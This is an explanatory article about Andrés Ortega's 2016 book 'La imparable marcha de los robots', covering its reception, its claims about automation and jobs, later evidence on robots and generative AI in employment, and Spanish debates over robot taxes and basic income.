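# Andrés Ortega's "La imparable marcha de los robots" (2016): its claims, its reception and what has come true

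## The book, its author and its reception

*La imparable marcha de los robots* ("The unstoppable march of the robots", 2016) is a book for general readers by the Spanish journalist and policy analyst Andrés Ortega. It is about how work, inequality, politics and people's idea of themselves change as machines take over more of what humans used to do. Alianza Editorial published the 288-page book in Madrid, priced at 17 euros, and there is also an electronic edition. In Spanish discussion of the book, *robolución*, from *robot* and *revolución*, means the change that robots bring to the economy and society.

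At the time, economists disagreed over whether digital technology amounted to a revolution, as Miguel Otero-Iglesias described in *La revolución digital y el futuro del trabajo* (2017). Robert Gordon, the best-known sceptic, held that a smartphone is worth less to its owner than running water, sewers and the electricity grid, and weak productivity figures across the rich countries seemed to support his view. Ryan Avent and others answered that great technologies take decades to show their full effects. Otero-Iglesias adds that electric light reached his parents' village in Galicia only in 1953. Ortega's title puts him with those who expected major change from the machines, but he is more guarded about whether that change would be good for people.

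### Andrés Ortega

Ortega's background is in politics and foreign affairs. He spent many years at El País, Spain's highest-circulation daily, as a commentator, editorial writer and correspondent in London and Brussels. According to The Globalist's author page, *Andrés Ortega*, he also ran the policy unit in the Spanish prime minister's office from 1994 to 1996 and again from 2008 to 2011. He served under Felipe González the first time and José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero the second. In between, he directed the Spanish edition of the magazine Foreign Policy. From 2014 to 2022 he was a senior research fellow for technological change and global governance at the Elcano Royal Institute, Spain's main think tank on international affairs. The robot book came out in 2016, early in his time there.

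Ortega is the grandson of the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and the son of José Ortega Spottorno, who founded El País. Mijail Palacios (2019), who interviewed him for the Peruvian newspaper Perú21, reports that Ortega began with civil engineering, failed at it, and turned to political science and international relations.

Ortega had already written about technology in *La fuerza de los pocos* ("The power of the few", 2007), which dealt with how it was beginning to give small groups a global reach. In 2019 he told Palacios that he would like to write a science-fiction novel to address matters that are hard to explain otherwise. According to his author note at Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy analysis site, he published a near-future novel, *Sé agua*, in 2025 and won the Jovellanos essay prize the same year for *Soledad sin solitud*. The essay's title refers to loneliness, which was already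 one of the themes of the 2016 book.

Ortega is not a roboticist or a labour economist, and he did not write as one. He gathered studies by universities, agencies and think tanks and put them into plain language. How far to trust a given forecast in the book therefore depends on the quality of the study behind it.

### The argument

Salvador Otamendi Fudio set out Ortega's reasoning at some length in a review titled "La imparable marcha de los robots", published in issue 162 of the Spanish journal *Nueva Revista*. He does not always separate Ortega's views from his own, but the line of thought is clear enough.

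The book starts with the history of tools. The wheel let people move heavy loads, the compass and the astrolabe helped them work out where they were, and electricity changed how they worked and lived. Each saved effort, but people still did the work.

Otamendi Fudio's argument depends most on its next step, the claim that robotics aims to replace the worker, where older tools only helped. On this account, the machines of the first industrial revolution performed simple functions, but the new ones perform complex ones, so for the first time an invention could let people give up certain jobs completely. Otamendi Fudio grants that earlier industrial revolutions freed people from some heavy occupations, but says they never did so entirely. That claim is too strong, because electric street lighting eliminated the lamplighter's job and automatic exchanges eliminated those of most switchboard operators.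 The argument needs only a wider range of occupations to be exposed at once, including those that call for judgement, and that could be new.

The reason offered for why machines can now manage complex work that they could not before is that they learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A program tries an action, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Programmers could once automate only what somebody understood well enough to spell out, but with this method nobody has to write down the right move in advance. Otamendi Fudio writes that machines will improve in this way with no need for human intervention. That goes a little far, since people still decide what earns a good score.

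Ortega warns that very few governments or companies have a comprehensive plan for the coming economic, social and moral choices. Spain sells some robot components but is far behind Japan, the leader in most branches of robotics. Spanish schools still prepare pupils for the economic models of the past and leave out newer ones such as the sharing economy, an example typical of the time of writing. The worry that machines will make people redundant is much older than the book. Bertrand Russell asked in 1951 whether human beings would be needed, when Turing and von Neumann were still working on the early computers.

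Otamendi Fudio also quotes Atsushi Yashuda, who headed robot policy at Japan's economy ministry, as saying that robots are meant for things people cannot do. This is in tension with the claim that the purpose of the new machines is to replace people. Ortega follows Yashuda's line in proposing a kind of new social contract in which humans and machines cooperate. The two positions are compatible if replacement is what the technology makes possible and cooperation is what a society may choose, provided that it prepares. On that reading, "unstoppable" describes the spread of the machines and leaves their effects open. The complaint about missing plans also becomes central, because without plans nobody makes that choice.

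### Robots, tasks and jobs

*Robotisation*, as Ortega uses the idea, is the handing of human tasks to machines or programs, including artificial intelligence, which is much broader than what most people picture. *Nosotros, Robots* (2018), Fundación Telefónica's visitors' guide to an exhibition that Ortega curated, notes that engineers, sociologists and philosophers have no agreed definition of a robot. It uses the United States Army's definition of a robot as a device, made by humans, that can sense its surroundings, understand them and interact with them. The guide lists four parts of a robot: sensors, a physical machine that moves and acts, a program that makes the decisions, and a source of energy. It treats artificial intelligence as something a robot may contain. A welding arm on a car line is therefore a robot, while a program that drafts contracts is not, because it has no body, but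 both count as robotisation in Ortega's sense.

Ortega's examples show that he used "robots" in a broad sense. One passage that Otero-Iglesias quotes from the book compares the three largest companies of Detroit in 1990 with the three largest of Silicon Valley in 2014, which did not make their money from robots. This broad sense makes his forecasts harder to check. A prediction about "robots" might fail for walking machines and come true for software, and a sympathetic reader could still count it as a success. It helps to ask which of the two each claim was about.

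The other important distinction is between a task and a job. A job consists of many tasks, and a machine can take over some of them without eliminating the job. Otero-Iglesias gives the examples of judges and carers for old people. He expects both to use machines far more but still to be needed, because their work combines many delicate and varied duties. Even so, automating some tasks may reduce the number of jobs. If ten clerks each lose half their tasks to a program, every job still includes work that only a person can do, but five clerks may be enough to do it.

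Otamendi Fudio opens with the automation of human *tasks* and, a few pages later, moves on to people giving up certain *jobs* completely. The second claim needs much stronger evidence. Watching a machine perform a task is enough to show that it can, but to show that an occupation is disappearing, one has to count the people in it over several years and rule out other reasons for any decline.

### How readers received it

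The book's traceable reception consists only of one full review, one essay that draws on it, and a few later interviews and profiles. Reviews from El País, El Mundo, ABC or La Vanguardia are not easy to find today, though they may exist. It would be a little surprising if El País, Ortega's former newspaper, had ignored the book. Still, nothing on record suggests that it set off a public debate.

Otamendi Fudio praises the book for its breadth, covering emotions, loneliness and war as well as the economy, and for its quantity of data, which he sees as a sign of serious preparation. He also finds that Ortega clearly explains the book's many terms that a lay reader may not know, such as "affective computing" (programs that recognise and imitate emotions), "digital swarm" and "leisure class", without heavy definitions. His one reservation is about the new social contract, which he calls transhumanist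 in tone and expects to please some readers and drive others away. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should extend their bodies and minds with technology.

The review is of limited use as a test of the book. Otamendi Fudio repeats the main questions (whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones, whether the middle classes will suffer too, and whether the gap between rich and poor countries will widen) and says they are hard to answer. He does not check any forecast against the study behind it.

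Otero-Iglesias's essay, published in the magazine Letras Libres in October 2017, is about the digital revolution in general. He cites Ortega three times: for his description of the fourth industrial revolution (automation, big data, robots and artificial intelligence arriving together), for the Detroit comparison, and for the idea that robots will become extensions of our bodies and turn us all into something like cyborgs. He doubts the most alarming forecast of the day, that machines would eliminate half of all jobs. Otero-Iglesias was Ortega's colleague at the Elcano Royal Institute, where he was the senior researcher on the European economy. His citations show that people in Ortega's own circle read the book and found it useful, but they are weaker evidence of its influence than a stranger's would be.

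Otamendi Fudio and Otero-Iglesias both identify the prospect of becoming part machine as the book's divisive idea. Otero-Iglesias writes that it excites some people and panics others, and Otamendi Fudio had said almost the same. Neither expects the pages on employment to split readers in that way, although most of the public argument about robots was then about employment.

Edgeryders, which ran a community-journalism project with European Union money, makes a larger claim for the book in *On Digitalisation, Industrialisation and loss of jobs during transitions between systems*, a short profile of Ortega from the pandemic years. It describes the book as the first on robots to be published in Spain. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the reading list in Fundación Telefónica's guide includes two earlier ones, both from Madrid publishers: Mario Taddei's *Los robots de Leonardo* (2010),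 on Leonardo da Vinci's machines, and Elena García Armada's *Robots* (2015). García Armada is a researcher at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) who, according to the CSIC press release *Elena García Armada* (2022), created the first exoskeleton for children.

Perhaps Edgeryders meant something narrower, such as the first book in Spain on what robots do to society. That version is harder to refute, but it has competition too. Ford (2016), in *El auge de los robots*, treated robots and the loss of jobs, and the Spanish translation went on sale on 21 June of the same year as Ortega's book. Two years before that, the Spanish professor Antonio López Peláez had edited *The Robotics Divide* (2014), a scholarly volume on the new frontier that robots might open, though in English and with a London publisher. Ortega may still have been the first Spanish author to write on the subject for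 a general public at home. Nobody seems to have shown it, and Edgeryders' profile is vague about dates in any case. (So are others: The Globalist puts the book in 2017 and Fundación Telefónica in 2014.)

### "Nosotros, robots"

The exhibition "Nosotros, robots" ("We, robots") revived Ortega's themes. Fundación Telefónica, the cultural foundation of the Spanish telecommunications company, issued the exhibition guide in 2018. The show travelled to Lima the following year and ran there until 17 November. Its pieces included a mechanical knight that Leonardo designed around 1495, a Japanese tin toy, the Terminator and Paro, a sensor-filled plush seal that clinics use with dementia patients. The foundation's introduction is written in the voice of the robots, who announce that the *robolución* has arrived and that they are not going away.

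In an interview printed in Fundación Telefónica's guide, Ortega named four ideas he wanted visitors to take away from the exhibition. The first was that robotics was growing explosively, in both factories and services. The second was that robots were a centuries-old dream that had only really taken off in the 1950s. The third was that robots relieved people of hard work and also did things people could not, at scales too small or too large for human hands. The fourth was that society had to organise itself for the change, especially for the transition, which had already begun. The first and fourth ideas are close to the book's argument. The interview is more optimistic in tone than the book, as one might expect for an exhibition with activities for children.

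When the interviewer asked whether Spanish society was ready, Ortega replied that no society was, and that preparation should start now, including in schools. His favourite exhibit was a humanoid from the Carlos III University of Madrid. It was broken, but he thought it taught visitors what a robot is, and it drew attention to Spanish research that often goes unnoticed. Asked for the worst thing about living with robots, he said that machines might take over tasks that many millions of people now perform, while the new jobs went to people with different training.

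## Jobs, the middle class and political discontent

### Detroit and Silicon Valley

The book's most vivid evidence about employment is a comparison of Detroit in 1990 with Silicon Valley in 2014, which Otero-Iglesias quotes in full. Detroit's three largest companies employed 1.2 million people, while Silicon Valley's three largest earned almost the same revenue with 137,000. The last two rows below are calculated by division.

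| | Detroit, 1990 | Silicon Valley, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $250 billion | $247 billion |
| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |
| Market value | $36 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Revenue per employee | about $208,000 | about $1.8 million |
| Market value per employee | $30,000 | about $8 million |

The numbers come from Michael Chui and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey, whom Minter credits in *Hyperscale Business and the Stat of the Day*. They appeared in at least two articles. McKinsey Quarterly's *Competition at the digital edge* puts the market value of the Silicon Valley companies at "over $1 trillion", while the Financial Times' *Digital era brings hyperscale challenges* gives $1.09 trillion. Ortega's book has the latter figure, so his numbers probably trace back to the Financial Times article. Both articles offer advice to managers and are not about unemployment. They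 use the comparison to show that a company with automated processes can grow enormously without hiring in proportion.

The Detroit companies were General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, and the American site WorkingNation identifies the three technology companies as Apple, Google and Facebook. All the revenues are nominal, which McKinsey Quarterly states but Ortega's passage does not. American consumer prices rose by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, so Detroit's $250 billion was worth about $450 billion in 2014 dollars, or roughly $375,000 per employee. Adjusting for inflation reduces the technology companies' lead in revenue per employee from almost nine times to a little under five. Fu and Jones (2017), in *Tech Giants Earned More Than $1 Million Per U.S. Worker In 2016*, made the same correction for a later pair of years. The carmakers' 1996 revenue was $376 billion, close to what the technology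 companies earned in 2016, but it was worth $546.7 billion in 2016 dollars.

The choice of companies also matters. Apple, Google and Facebook were the Valley's largest by market value. Hewlett-Packard would have ranked second by revenue, and it had about 300,000 employees, more than twice as many as those three combined.

The headcounts also leave out people who work for suppliers. Contractors in Asia assemble Apple's phones, and their staff are not among the 137,000. Fu and Jones put the cost of assembling an iPhone 7 at $5, which suggests cheap labour elsewhere more than an absence of labour. The Detroit carmakers of 1990 still made many of their own parts, and General Motors only later spun off its parts division as Delphi. Some of the difference in headcount therefore reflects how much work each company contracted out.

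The most serious problem with the comparison is that the two groups make different things. Google sells advertising, and no machine at Google replaced a welder in Michigan. To measure automation, one would have to follow the same product over time and count the people needed to make it. Techdirt's *Bogus Comparison Between Detroit In 1990 And Silicon Valley In 2012*, a response to an earlier version circulating in March 2014, points out that Japanese and German competitors had already badly weakened Detroit by 1990. It also objects that the comparison ignores jobs the internet created outside Silicon Valley.

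Detroit did lose jobs to automation, but much of that loss happened earlier. The Lowdown Blog's *Dominance Then and Now* (2017), a repost of an article by the journalist Alexis Madrigal, quotes the historian Thomas Sugrue as saying that the city lost more than 130,000 manufacturing jobs between 1948 and 1967, when its car industry was at its peak.

The comparison works better as evidence about inequality. Market value per employee was more than 250 times higher in Silicon Valley, a far larger gap than in revenue. Share prices reflect investors' hopes as well as earnings, and 1990 was a poor year for carmakers. Even so, a very successful company can now make its shareholders rich while employing relatively few people.

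### Who loses work

Ortega asks whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. According to the review in Nueva Revista, he means the most repetitive and manual jobs. He assumes, as most people did in 2016, that manual work is in the most danger.

Otero-Iglesias answers that machines have always destroyed many jobs in the short run and created more in the long run, though he adds that nobody knows whether this will happen again. He worries about the transition, when workers with little training lose their jobs to machines and lack the skills for the new ones. Employers compete for scarce specialists and push up their pay, while wages for jobs that need little training stay flat because too many people compete for those jobs. On this account, inequality can grow even if the total number of jobs also grows.

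Ortega gives the example of Amazon, which threatens small shopkeepers but has created more jobs than it has destroyed, according to studies he does not name. Many of the new jobs are in packing and delivery, and Amazon was investing in drones to make delivery cheaper, so these jobs may be only a stage before further automation. Low wages delay that step, since machines become more attractive as wages rise.

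Fear of mass technological unemployment has risen and faded before. Lahera Sánchez (2022), of the Complutense University of Madrid, compares the recent alarm about AI with a similar one in the late 1970s. Past false alarms give some reason to be cautious about new forecasts, but they do not refute them, because the machines are different each time.

Ortega became more specific after the book. In 2019 he told Palacios that, by then-current estimates, automation would eliminate 20% to 21% of jobs. He named neither the source nor a date, so the forecast is nearly impossible to test. He contrasted it with the World Economic Forum's expectation of more jobs in activities that did not yet exist. Asked whether everyone would need to program, as everyone needs to read, he said no, because programming itself was becoming automatic. He was right about this early, as AI systems now write a large share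 of new software. His answer is a little at odds with his advice in the same interview to study science, mathematics, technology and engineering.

By 2023 Ortega's emphasis had moved from the automation of jobs to the automation of tasks. In *AI*, an article for Agenda Pública, he suggested that steady employment might give way to a patchwork of tasks for different clients (Ortega, 2023). The estimates he cited were also much milder. The World Economic Forum expected employers in 45 economies to create 69 million jobs and cut 83 million over five years, a net loss of 14 million, or 2% of the jobs it covered. Ortega conceded that it might seem audacious to raise the subject while employment was growing in many rich countries.

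### The middle class and the vote

In the 2023 article Ortega also concluded that the middle classes were being hollowed out. He drew on the American labour economist David Autor, who found that recent decades had produced more high-paid occupations and more low-paid services. Economists call this *labour polarisation*, meaning that work grows at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrinks in the middle. Ortega also pointed to the jobs that banks and carmakers had automated away. In his view, Donald Trump had understood the hollowing out of the middle classes well enough to reach the White House.

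Ortega was already writing about the middle class and political discontent in 2016, the year of the book. His column for the Elcano Royal Institute, *Global Spectator*, included "The US: votes of rage" on 9 February and "Middle classes cut down to size" on 1 March, months before Trump's election. In the second, he described the middle classes of Europe and the United States as in free fall while those of emerging economies grew.

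In 2017, Otero-Iglesias similarly called Trump a consequence of a technological shock, but he summed up that shock in the word "globalisation". This treats automation in local factories and competition from factories in China as one cause, and voters might also confuse the two. They require different remedies, so it matters how much each contributed.

Ortega's main evidence on this point is a British study, *Automation or Globalization?* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022). Chen and colleagues had no record of which towns used robots, so they estimated robot use in 352 local authority districts. For each district, they took the share of workers in each industry in 1984, before robots were common, multiplied it by the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 1993 and 2007, and added up the results. They took the robot growth figures from five other European countries so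 that a boom or slump in Britain would not distort them. A car-making city such as Coventry scores high on this measure. Chen and colleagues built a similar measure for Chinese imports and compared both with the change in the share of people in work.

One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of about 0.5 percentage points in that share. Chen and colleagues converted this into roughly nine lost jobs per robot. Britain added 3,592 robots over the period, which implies 32,328 lost jobs at nine per robot. The equivalent figure for Chinese imports is 21,109.

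Ortega repeats these numbers correctly but dates them to 1993–2015 instead of 1991–2007. Chen and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2007 to keep the financial crisis out of the results. They ran the longer period only as a check, and found smaller effects. They rightly advise readers to take the job totals "with a pinch of salt", because the figure of 32,328 jobs is calculated from a number rounded to nine. That figure is only about 0.1% of British employment. An earlier version by Chen and Frey put the effect of a robot at 1.18 points, more than twice the later estimate.

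Ortega's conclusion that robots did more damage than China is also slightly overstated. When Chen and colleagues compared typical differences in exposure between places, they found effects of 0.16 points for robots and 0.13 for imports, which they call similar. Their method compares places with one another, so it can miss jobs that robots create elsewhere by making companies more productive. Other researchers found that new jobs in other sectors offset the factory losses in Germany and Italy. The Oxford Martin School's *Is the robot revolution compatible with maintaining workers livelihoods in the UK?* (2023) reports that Frey and his two colleagues partly credit stronger German trade unions.

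A 2023 New Statesman article on Frey notes that the votes for Brexit and Trump were strongest in places that had lost skilled industrial jobs. Yet Chen and colleagues found no link between a district's support for leaving the European Union and its exposure to either robots or Chinese imports. They argue that Britain had too few robots for them to have swung the vote. The study Ortega cites for his economic argument therefore does not support his political one, at least in Britain. The British result does not settle what happened in the United States, which had more robots per worker. Industrial decline plausibly feeds anger, but robots are only one cause of that decline.

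### The record since 2016

Ortega was right that robots would keep spreading. In a September 2026 press release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics reported that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. About 5 million are now in use, more than double the number seven years earlier. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. In 2019 Ortega attributed a worldwide boom to China's rapid robotisation, and that explanation has held up very well.

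By contrast, robot installations in the European Union fell by 11% in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Spain installed only about 4,300 robots, down 15%.

These figures partly answer the question about rich and poor economies. China was never likely to fall behind, and India now ranks sixth in the world for installations, with almost 10,500 new robots. But China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany accounted for about four-fifths of installations. Most poor countries install very few robots, and robots could still erode the advantage that low wages give them.

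According to the national Labour Force Survey, the number of people in work in Spain rose from about 18.5 million at the end of 2016 to about 22.4 million in the autumn of 2025, while unemployment fell from over 18% to about 10.5%. Much of this was recovery from a deep recession, helped by immigration, so it is not evidence that machines create jobs, but it does show that they had not made work scarce by 2025.

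The newer evidence is mostly about generative AI and young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among older workers.

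Companies seem to have adjusted more by hiring fewer beginners than by dismissing people. Employment has fallen mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, and it is flat or rising where AI mainly helps the worker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and weaker at what people learn on the job. They do not claim to have proved that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends started before AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller differences.

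French researchers found much the same pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, from October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts are also ending, and companies that use AI intensively employ about as many people as comparable evidence from other companies would suggest. Total employment can therefore stay level while fewer newcomers are hired.

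Canada is the main counterexample. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI explains the fall in youth hiring there, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). A weak economy can reduce youth hiring on its own. The American and French comparisons are designed to exclude the effects of general slumps, so the Canadian result does not refute them, but it is a good reason not to blame AI every time a young person fails to find a job.

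The best evidence on wages in Spain comes from Juan Gabriel Rodríguez, an economist at the Complutense University, who discussed his research in the "la Caixa" Foundation's *We don't know whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates* (2026). He found that over two decades technological change, particularly the automation of tasks, had affected Spanish wages far more than globalisation or education. It raised pay at the top, where technology helps skilled people do more, and held it down in the middle and at the bottom, with young people faring worst. Some displaced workers from the middle move up, but Rodríguez expects most to move down and compete for low-paid jobs, which depresses wages there too. This supports Ortega's claims about the middle classes more directly than the Detroit comparison does. Rodríguez says experts have reached no consensus on how the total number of jobs will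 change.

### Office work before manual work

In *De los algoritmos a los robots*, Dans (2023) recalls the old consensus that machines would first take the dull, dirty, dangerous and demeaning jobs. After ChatGPT and the image generators appeared, administrative and creative work looked more vulnerable. That same year, Ortega reported that the World Economic Forum had lowered its expectations for the automation of physical work and raised them for reasoning, communication and coordination, tasks he called "very middle class".

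AI use by sector fits this picture. In Canada, 65.6% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services had used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026, against 16.3% in hotels and restaurants and 17.5% in agriculture (Liang, *How AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). In France, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and links this to remote work, because the more easily people can do a job from home, the easier it is to automate. Work received and delivered on a computer can be automated without a physical robot.

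Over the longer term, automation affected factory work before office work. Industrial robots had been replacing factory workers for decades, as the British study shows, and Rodríguez dates the squeeze on medium-skilled Spanish jobs to the early 2000s. After 2022, however, software reached educated beginners before robots reached most cleaners, cooks and carers. The effects of this software may still be at an early stage. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, found that 67% of French companies with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those companies had seen a gain in productivity. The companies expected larger gains, and a moderate loss of jobs, over the next three years.

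Rodríguez thinks that low-paid physical work such as hospitality and care for the elderly will survive, though perhaps with stagnant wages. That depends on robots remaining clumsy, and they are improving. The International Federation of Robotics says advances in AI, machine vision and sensing have widened what robots can do, and Mercedes-Benz has been testing humanoid robots in its plants. Private homes, with stairs, pets and frail patients, are much harder for robots than factories, where the parts and surroundings are predictable.

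## What governments should do: training, taxes, income support and a pause

Ortega's best-documented advice to governments in the book is to prepare, which is why he complains that plans are missing and schools are backward-looking. The reviewer in Nueva Revista says Ortega criticizes schools from a strictly economic angle. His complaint seems to be that pupils will not suit future employers, rather than that they are missing a rounded education.

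It is harder to say what schools should teach instead. In 2019 Ortega told Palacios that, according to the World Economic Forum, 65% of the new jobs awaiting children then in primary school did not yet exist. Valverde (2017), in *¿Un impuesto a los robots es la solución para las pensiones?*, had already reported a higher figure from Spain's employment minister, Fátima Báñez, who said that eight in ten young people then studying would work in jobs or functions that did not yet exist. Nobody can have measured either number, and the Forum had introduced its 65% as a "popular estimate". If the numbers were right, they would be an argument against any detailed new curriculum, because a school cannot train children for an occupation that nobody can describe.

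Ortega recommended scientific and technical subjects, and advised people to expect to relearn throughout life. The second recommendation is sounder because it does not depend on guessing which occupations will grow. He also disagreed with his grandfather, who thought the humanities had no future. He said that nearly all companies working on AI now bring sociologists, historians and philosophers into their discussions.

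Ortega's complaint about missing plans applies less now. Spain adopted a national AI strategy in December 2020 and another in May 2024. They deal mostly with computing power, research, skills and companies' use of AI, whereas Ortega wanted a plan that also covered the social and moral choices.

### Taxing robots

Neither of the two main accounts of the book attributes to Ortega a view on taxing robots or on paying everyone an income. Mercader Uguina, a professor of labour law in Madrid, discusses both ideas in *El impacto de la robótica y el futuro del trabajo* (2017), but he cites Ortega's book only in a footnote on the meaning of the word "robot". He cites Martin Ford on basic income. This suggests that Ortega made no distinctive proposal on either subject, though the evidence is thin.

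Ortega ended a June 2023 article for Agenda Pública by asking who would pay the taxes that maintain the welfare state, and whether it would be the machines and programs, "in other words, after all is said and done, capital". He left the question open. "Capital" is the more accurate term, because a robot owns nothing and its owner would have to pay any tax on it.

The question of taxing robots arises because governments raise so much of their money from wages. Fuenmayor (2025), in *Imposición sobre el trabajo*, reports that Spain raised 203 billion euros from social security contributions in 2024 and another 129 billion from personal income tax, and that work supplies 81% of the income subject to that tax. Contributions come to about 35% of gross pay, with the employer paying nearly 30 points and the worker a little over six. When a company replaces an employee on 24,000 euros a year with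 a machine, the state loses about 8,400 euros a year in contributions, plus the income tax. It may also have to pay for unemployment benefit and retraining. De la Feria and Grau Ruiz (2022), in *Why Tax Robots*, call this a double effect, and doubt that higher company profits would bring in enough corporate tax to make up for it.

In October 2016 Pepe Álvarez, the leader of the Spanish trade union UGT, demanded that robots pay social security for the workers they displaced. CIAT's *Taxes on robots?* records his demand and a similar one from Benoît Hamon, who was seeking the French Socialist nomination in January 2017. Carbajosa (2017) wrote in El País that the idea had looked like the exclusive territory of socialists and trade unionists until Bill Gates backed it. Gates reasoned that a worker creates value and pays tax on it, so a robot that takes over the work should yield the same tax.

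Supporters disagree about what to tax. Álvarez wanted companies that replace workers with machines to pay out of the extra margin they gain. The Swiss tax lawyer Xavier Oberson would tax them on an imputed wage, the pay a person would have received for the robot's work. Fuenmayor expects governments to begin with a tax on owning a robot. He thinks the law might later make robots legal persons, as it did with companies, and robots could then pay contributions, corporate tax or VAT. He rules out personal income tax because its rates rise with a person's wellbeing, which a robot does not have.

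To levy any of these taxes, governments would have to define a robot. Mercader Uguina compares two dictionary definitions. The Encyclopaedia Britannica defines a robot as any automatic machine that replaces human effort, whatever it looks like, which could include a dishwasher. One of Merriam-Webster's definitions requires the machine to resemble a human, which would exempt nearly every robot in a car factory. Both definitions may not cover software, such as a program that settles insurance claims.

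The Spanish debate contained a good illustration of the trouble this causes. According to the industry figures in Valverde, carmakers owned 48.5% of the robots operating in Spain, and their plants had added 10,300 jobs between 2012 and 2016. Banks had lost 30% of their jobs in eight years. Their association blamed mainly the financial crisis, but admitted that customers' move to phones and the internet played a part. A tax on physical robots would have charged the industry that was hiring and spared the one that was shrinking. (The carmakers were recovering from a slump, so their figures do not show that robots are harmless.)

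Álvarez's tax on margins avoids that problem because it also covers software. But a company's margin may also grow because steel gets cheaper or a competitor closes, and tax inspectors can't easily isolate the part due to automation. A tax broad enough to cover every kind of automation ends up close to a higher corporate tax. The imputed wage has a different flaw, which is that an old bank that replaces its cashiers would pay it, while an online bank that never had any might not.

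Felipe Serrano, an economist at the University of the Basque Country, warned in 2017 that companies would move abroad unless the whole European Union adopted the same tax. The risk is serious for factories, which can choose where to put the next production line, but smaller for hospitals or supermarkets. He also thought the tax would not rescue pensions, because the population was ageing too fast.

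Others objected to the principle. Antonio Garamendi, who led the small-business association Cepyme, asked whether anything was more reactionary than opposing innovation. In Universia Knowledge@Wharton's *Deben pagar impuestos los robots por trabajar*, an expert from Deusto Business School said the tax would discourage investment in innovation. A February 2017 column published by Afi, a Madrid consultancy, reported that critics found the idea of robots paying contributions a little ridiculous, since robots are not employees and earn no pension rights. That last objection is mostly about the word "contribution", because a pension system short of money would benefit from payments that create no pension rights.

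The worry about productivity is more substantial, especially for Spain, which already installs few robots. If companies automate less, they produce less, and the state has less to share out. Fuenmayor answers with an argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of about 25.5% and capital at about 5%. On those figures, the tax system already gives companies a reason to automate even where a machine is barely better than a person, and a modest levy on robots would correct this. This is the best argument for the tax, but it equally supports cutting taxes on work or withdrawing tax breaks for machines, which would be simpler because the law would not have to define a robot.

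South Korea did something similar when it announced in August 2017 that it would reduce tax relief for companies investing in automation. Newspapers called this the first robot tax, although it did not tax robots. The European Parliament had rejected an actual robot tax that February. Spain appears to have no robot tax either. On 9 February 2026 the Congress of Deputies hosted a conference on whether to introduce one, according to ILIA ETL Global's *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, and the Spanish press was still debating the question in June. Spain has instead made workers slightly more expensive relative to machines by charging an extra pension contribution on wages since 2023. The contribution reached 0.9% in 2026.

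### Basic income and minimum income

Supporters of a robot tax often want to spend it on a *universal basic income*, a regular state payment to everyone, whatever their means and whether or not they work. World Commerce Review's *Do robots dream of paying taxes* describes a plan popular in Silicon Valley to build robots that replace workers, have the government support those workers, and tax the robots to pay for it. Fuenmayor also pairs the tax with a basic income, more to restore a balance between owners and workers than to fill a hole in the budget. Xavier Ferràs of Esade business school gives another reason in *¿Llegara la IA a pagar impuestos* (2026). Robots can produce goods, but people without wages cannot buy them, so he thinks the economy would collapse without some redistribution. Such a collapse would require far greater job losses than any seen so far.

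In 2020 Spain chose a *minimum income*, the Ingreso Mínimo Vital, which the state pays only to people below an income limit. In 2025 a single adult with no income received about 659 euros a month, and one with 400 euros of other income received about 259. A basic income of the same size would have paid the full 659 euros to every adult, whatever their income.

Paying everyone is much simpler and much more expensive. Spain has about 41 million adults, so paying each of them 659 euros a month would cost about 324 billion euros a year, nearly as much as the 333 billion that social contributions and income tax together raised in 2024. The state could recover the payments to the well-off through income tax and stop paying some existing benefits, but no plausible tax on a few thousand new robots a year would cover the remaining cost.

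The minimum income has the opposite weakness. In *La cuestión de la Renta Mínima frente a la Renta Básica Universal*, García Delgado criticises the Spanish scheme for reaching few people and for slow, difficult paperwork. AIReF, Spain's fiscal watchdog, has estimated that more than half of eligible households do not apply. Last year's income may also disqualify a worker whose hours have fallen because of new software. Basic income avoids these problems, and some Spanish politicians remained interested in it. The Catalan government still had an office preparing a pilot in June 2024, when it invited the economist Guy Standing to give the lecture printed as *La renta básica universal será una realidad*.

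In 2017, Otero-Iglesias argued that small countries with developed welfare states might be able to afford a basic income, but that it could prove utopian for the United States or China. He also objected that work gives structure to many people's lives and that unemployed people tend to have low self-esteem. Swiss voters rejected basic income in 2016, partly for these reasons, he said. He conceded that many recipients would not sit at home watching television but would finally do work they cared about.

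Finland tested part of this in 2017 and 2018 by giving 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month, with no conditions. In the second year they worked about six days more than a comparison group, and they reported better wellbeing. A change in the benefit rules for other unemployed people makes the employment result harder to interpret, and people who know that a payment will end after two years have good reason to keep looking for work. Still, the experiment gives little support to the fear that unconditional payments make people idle.

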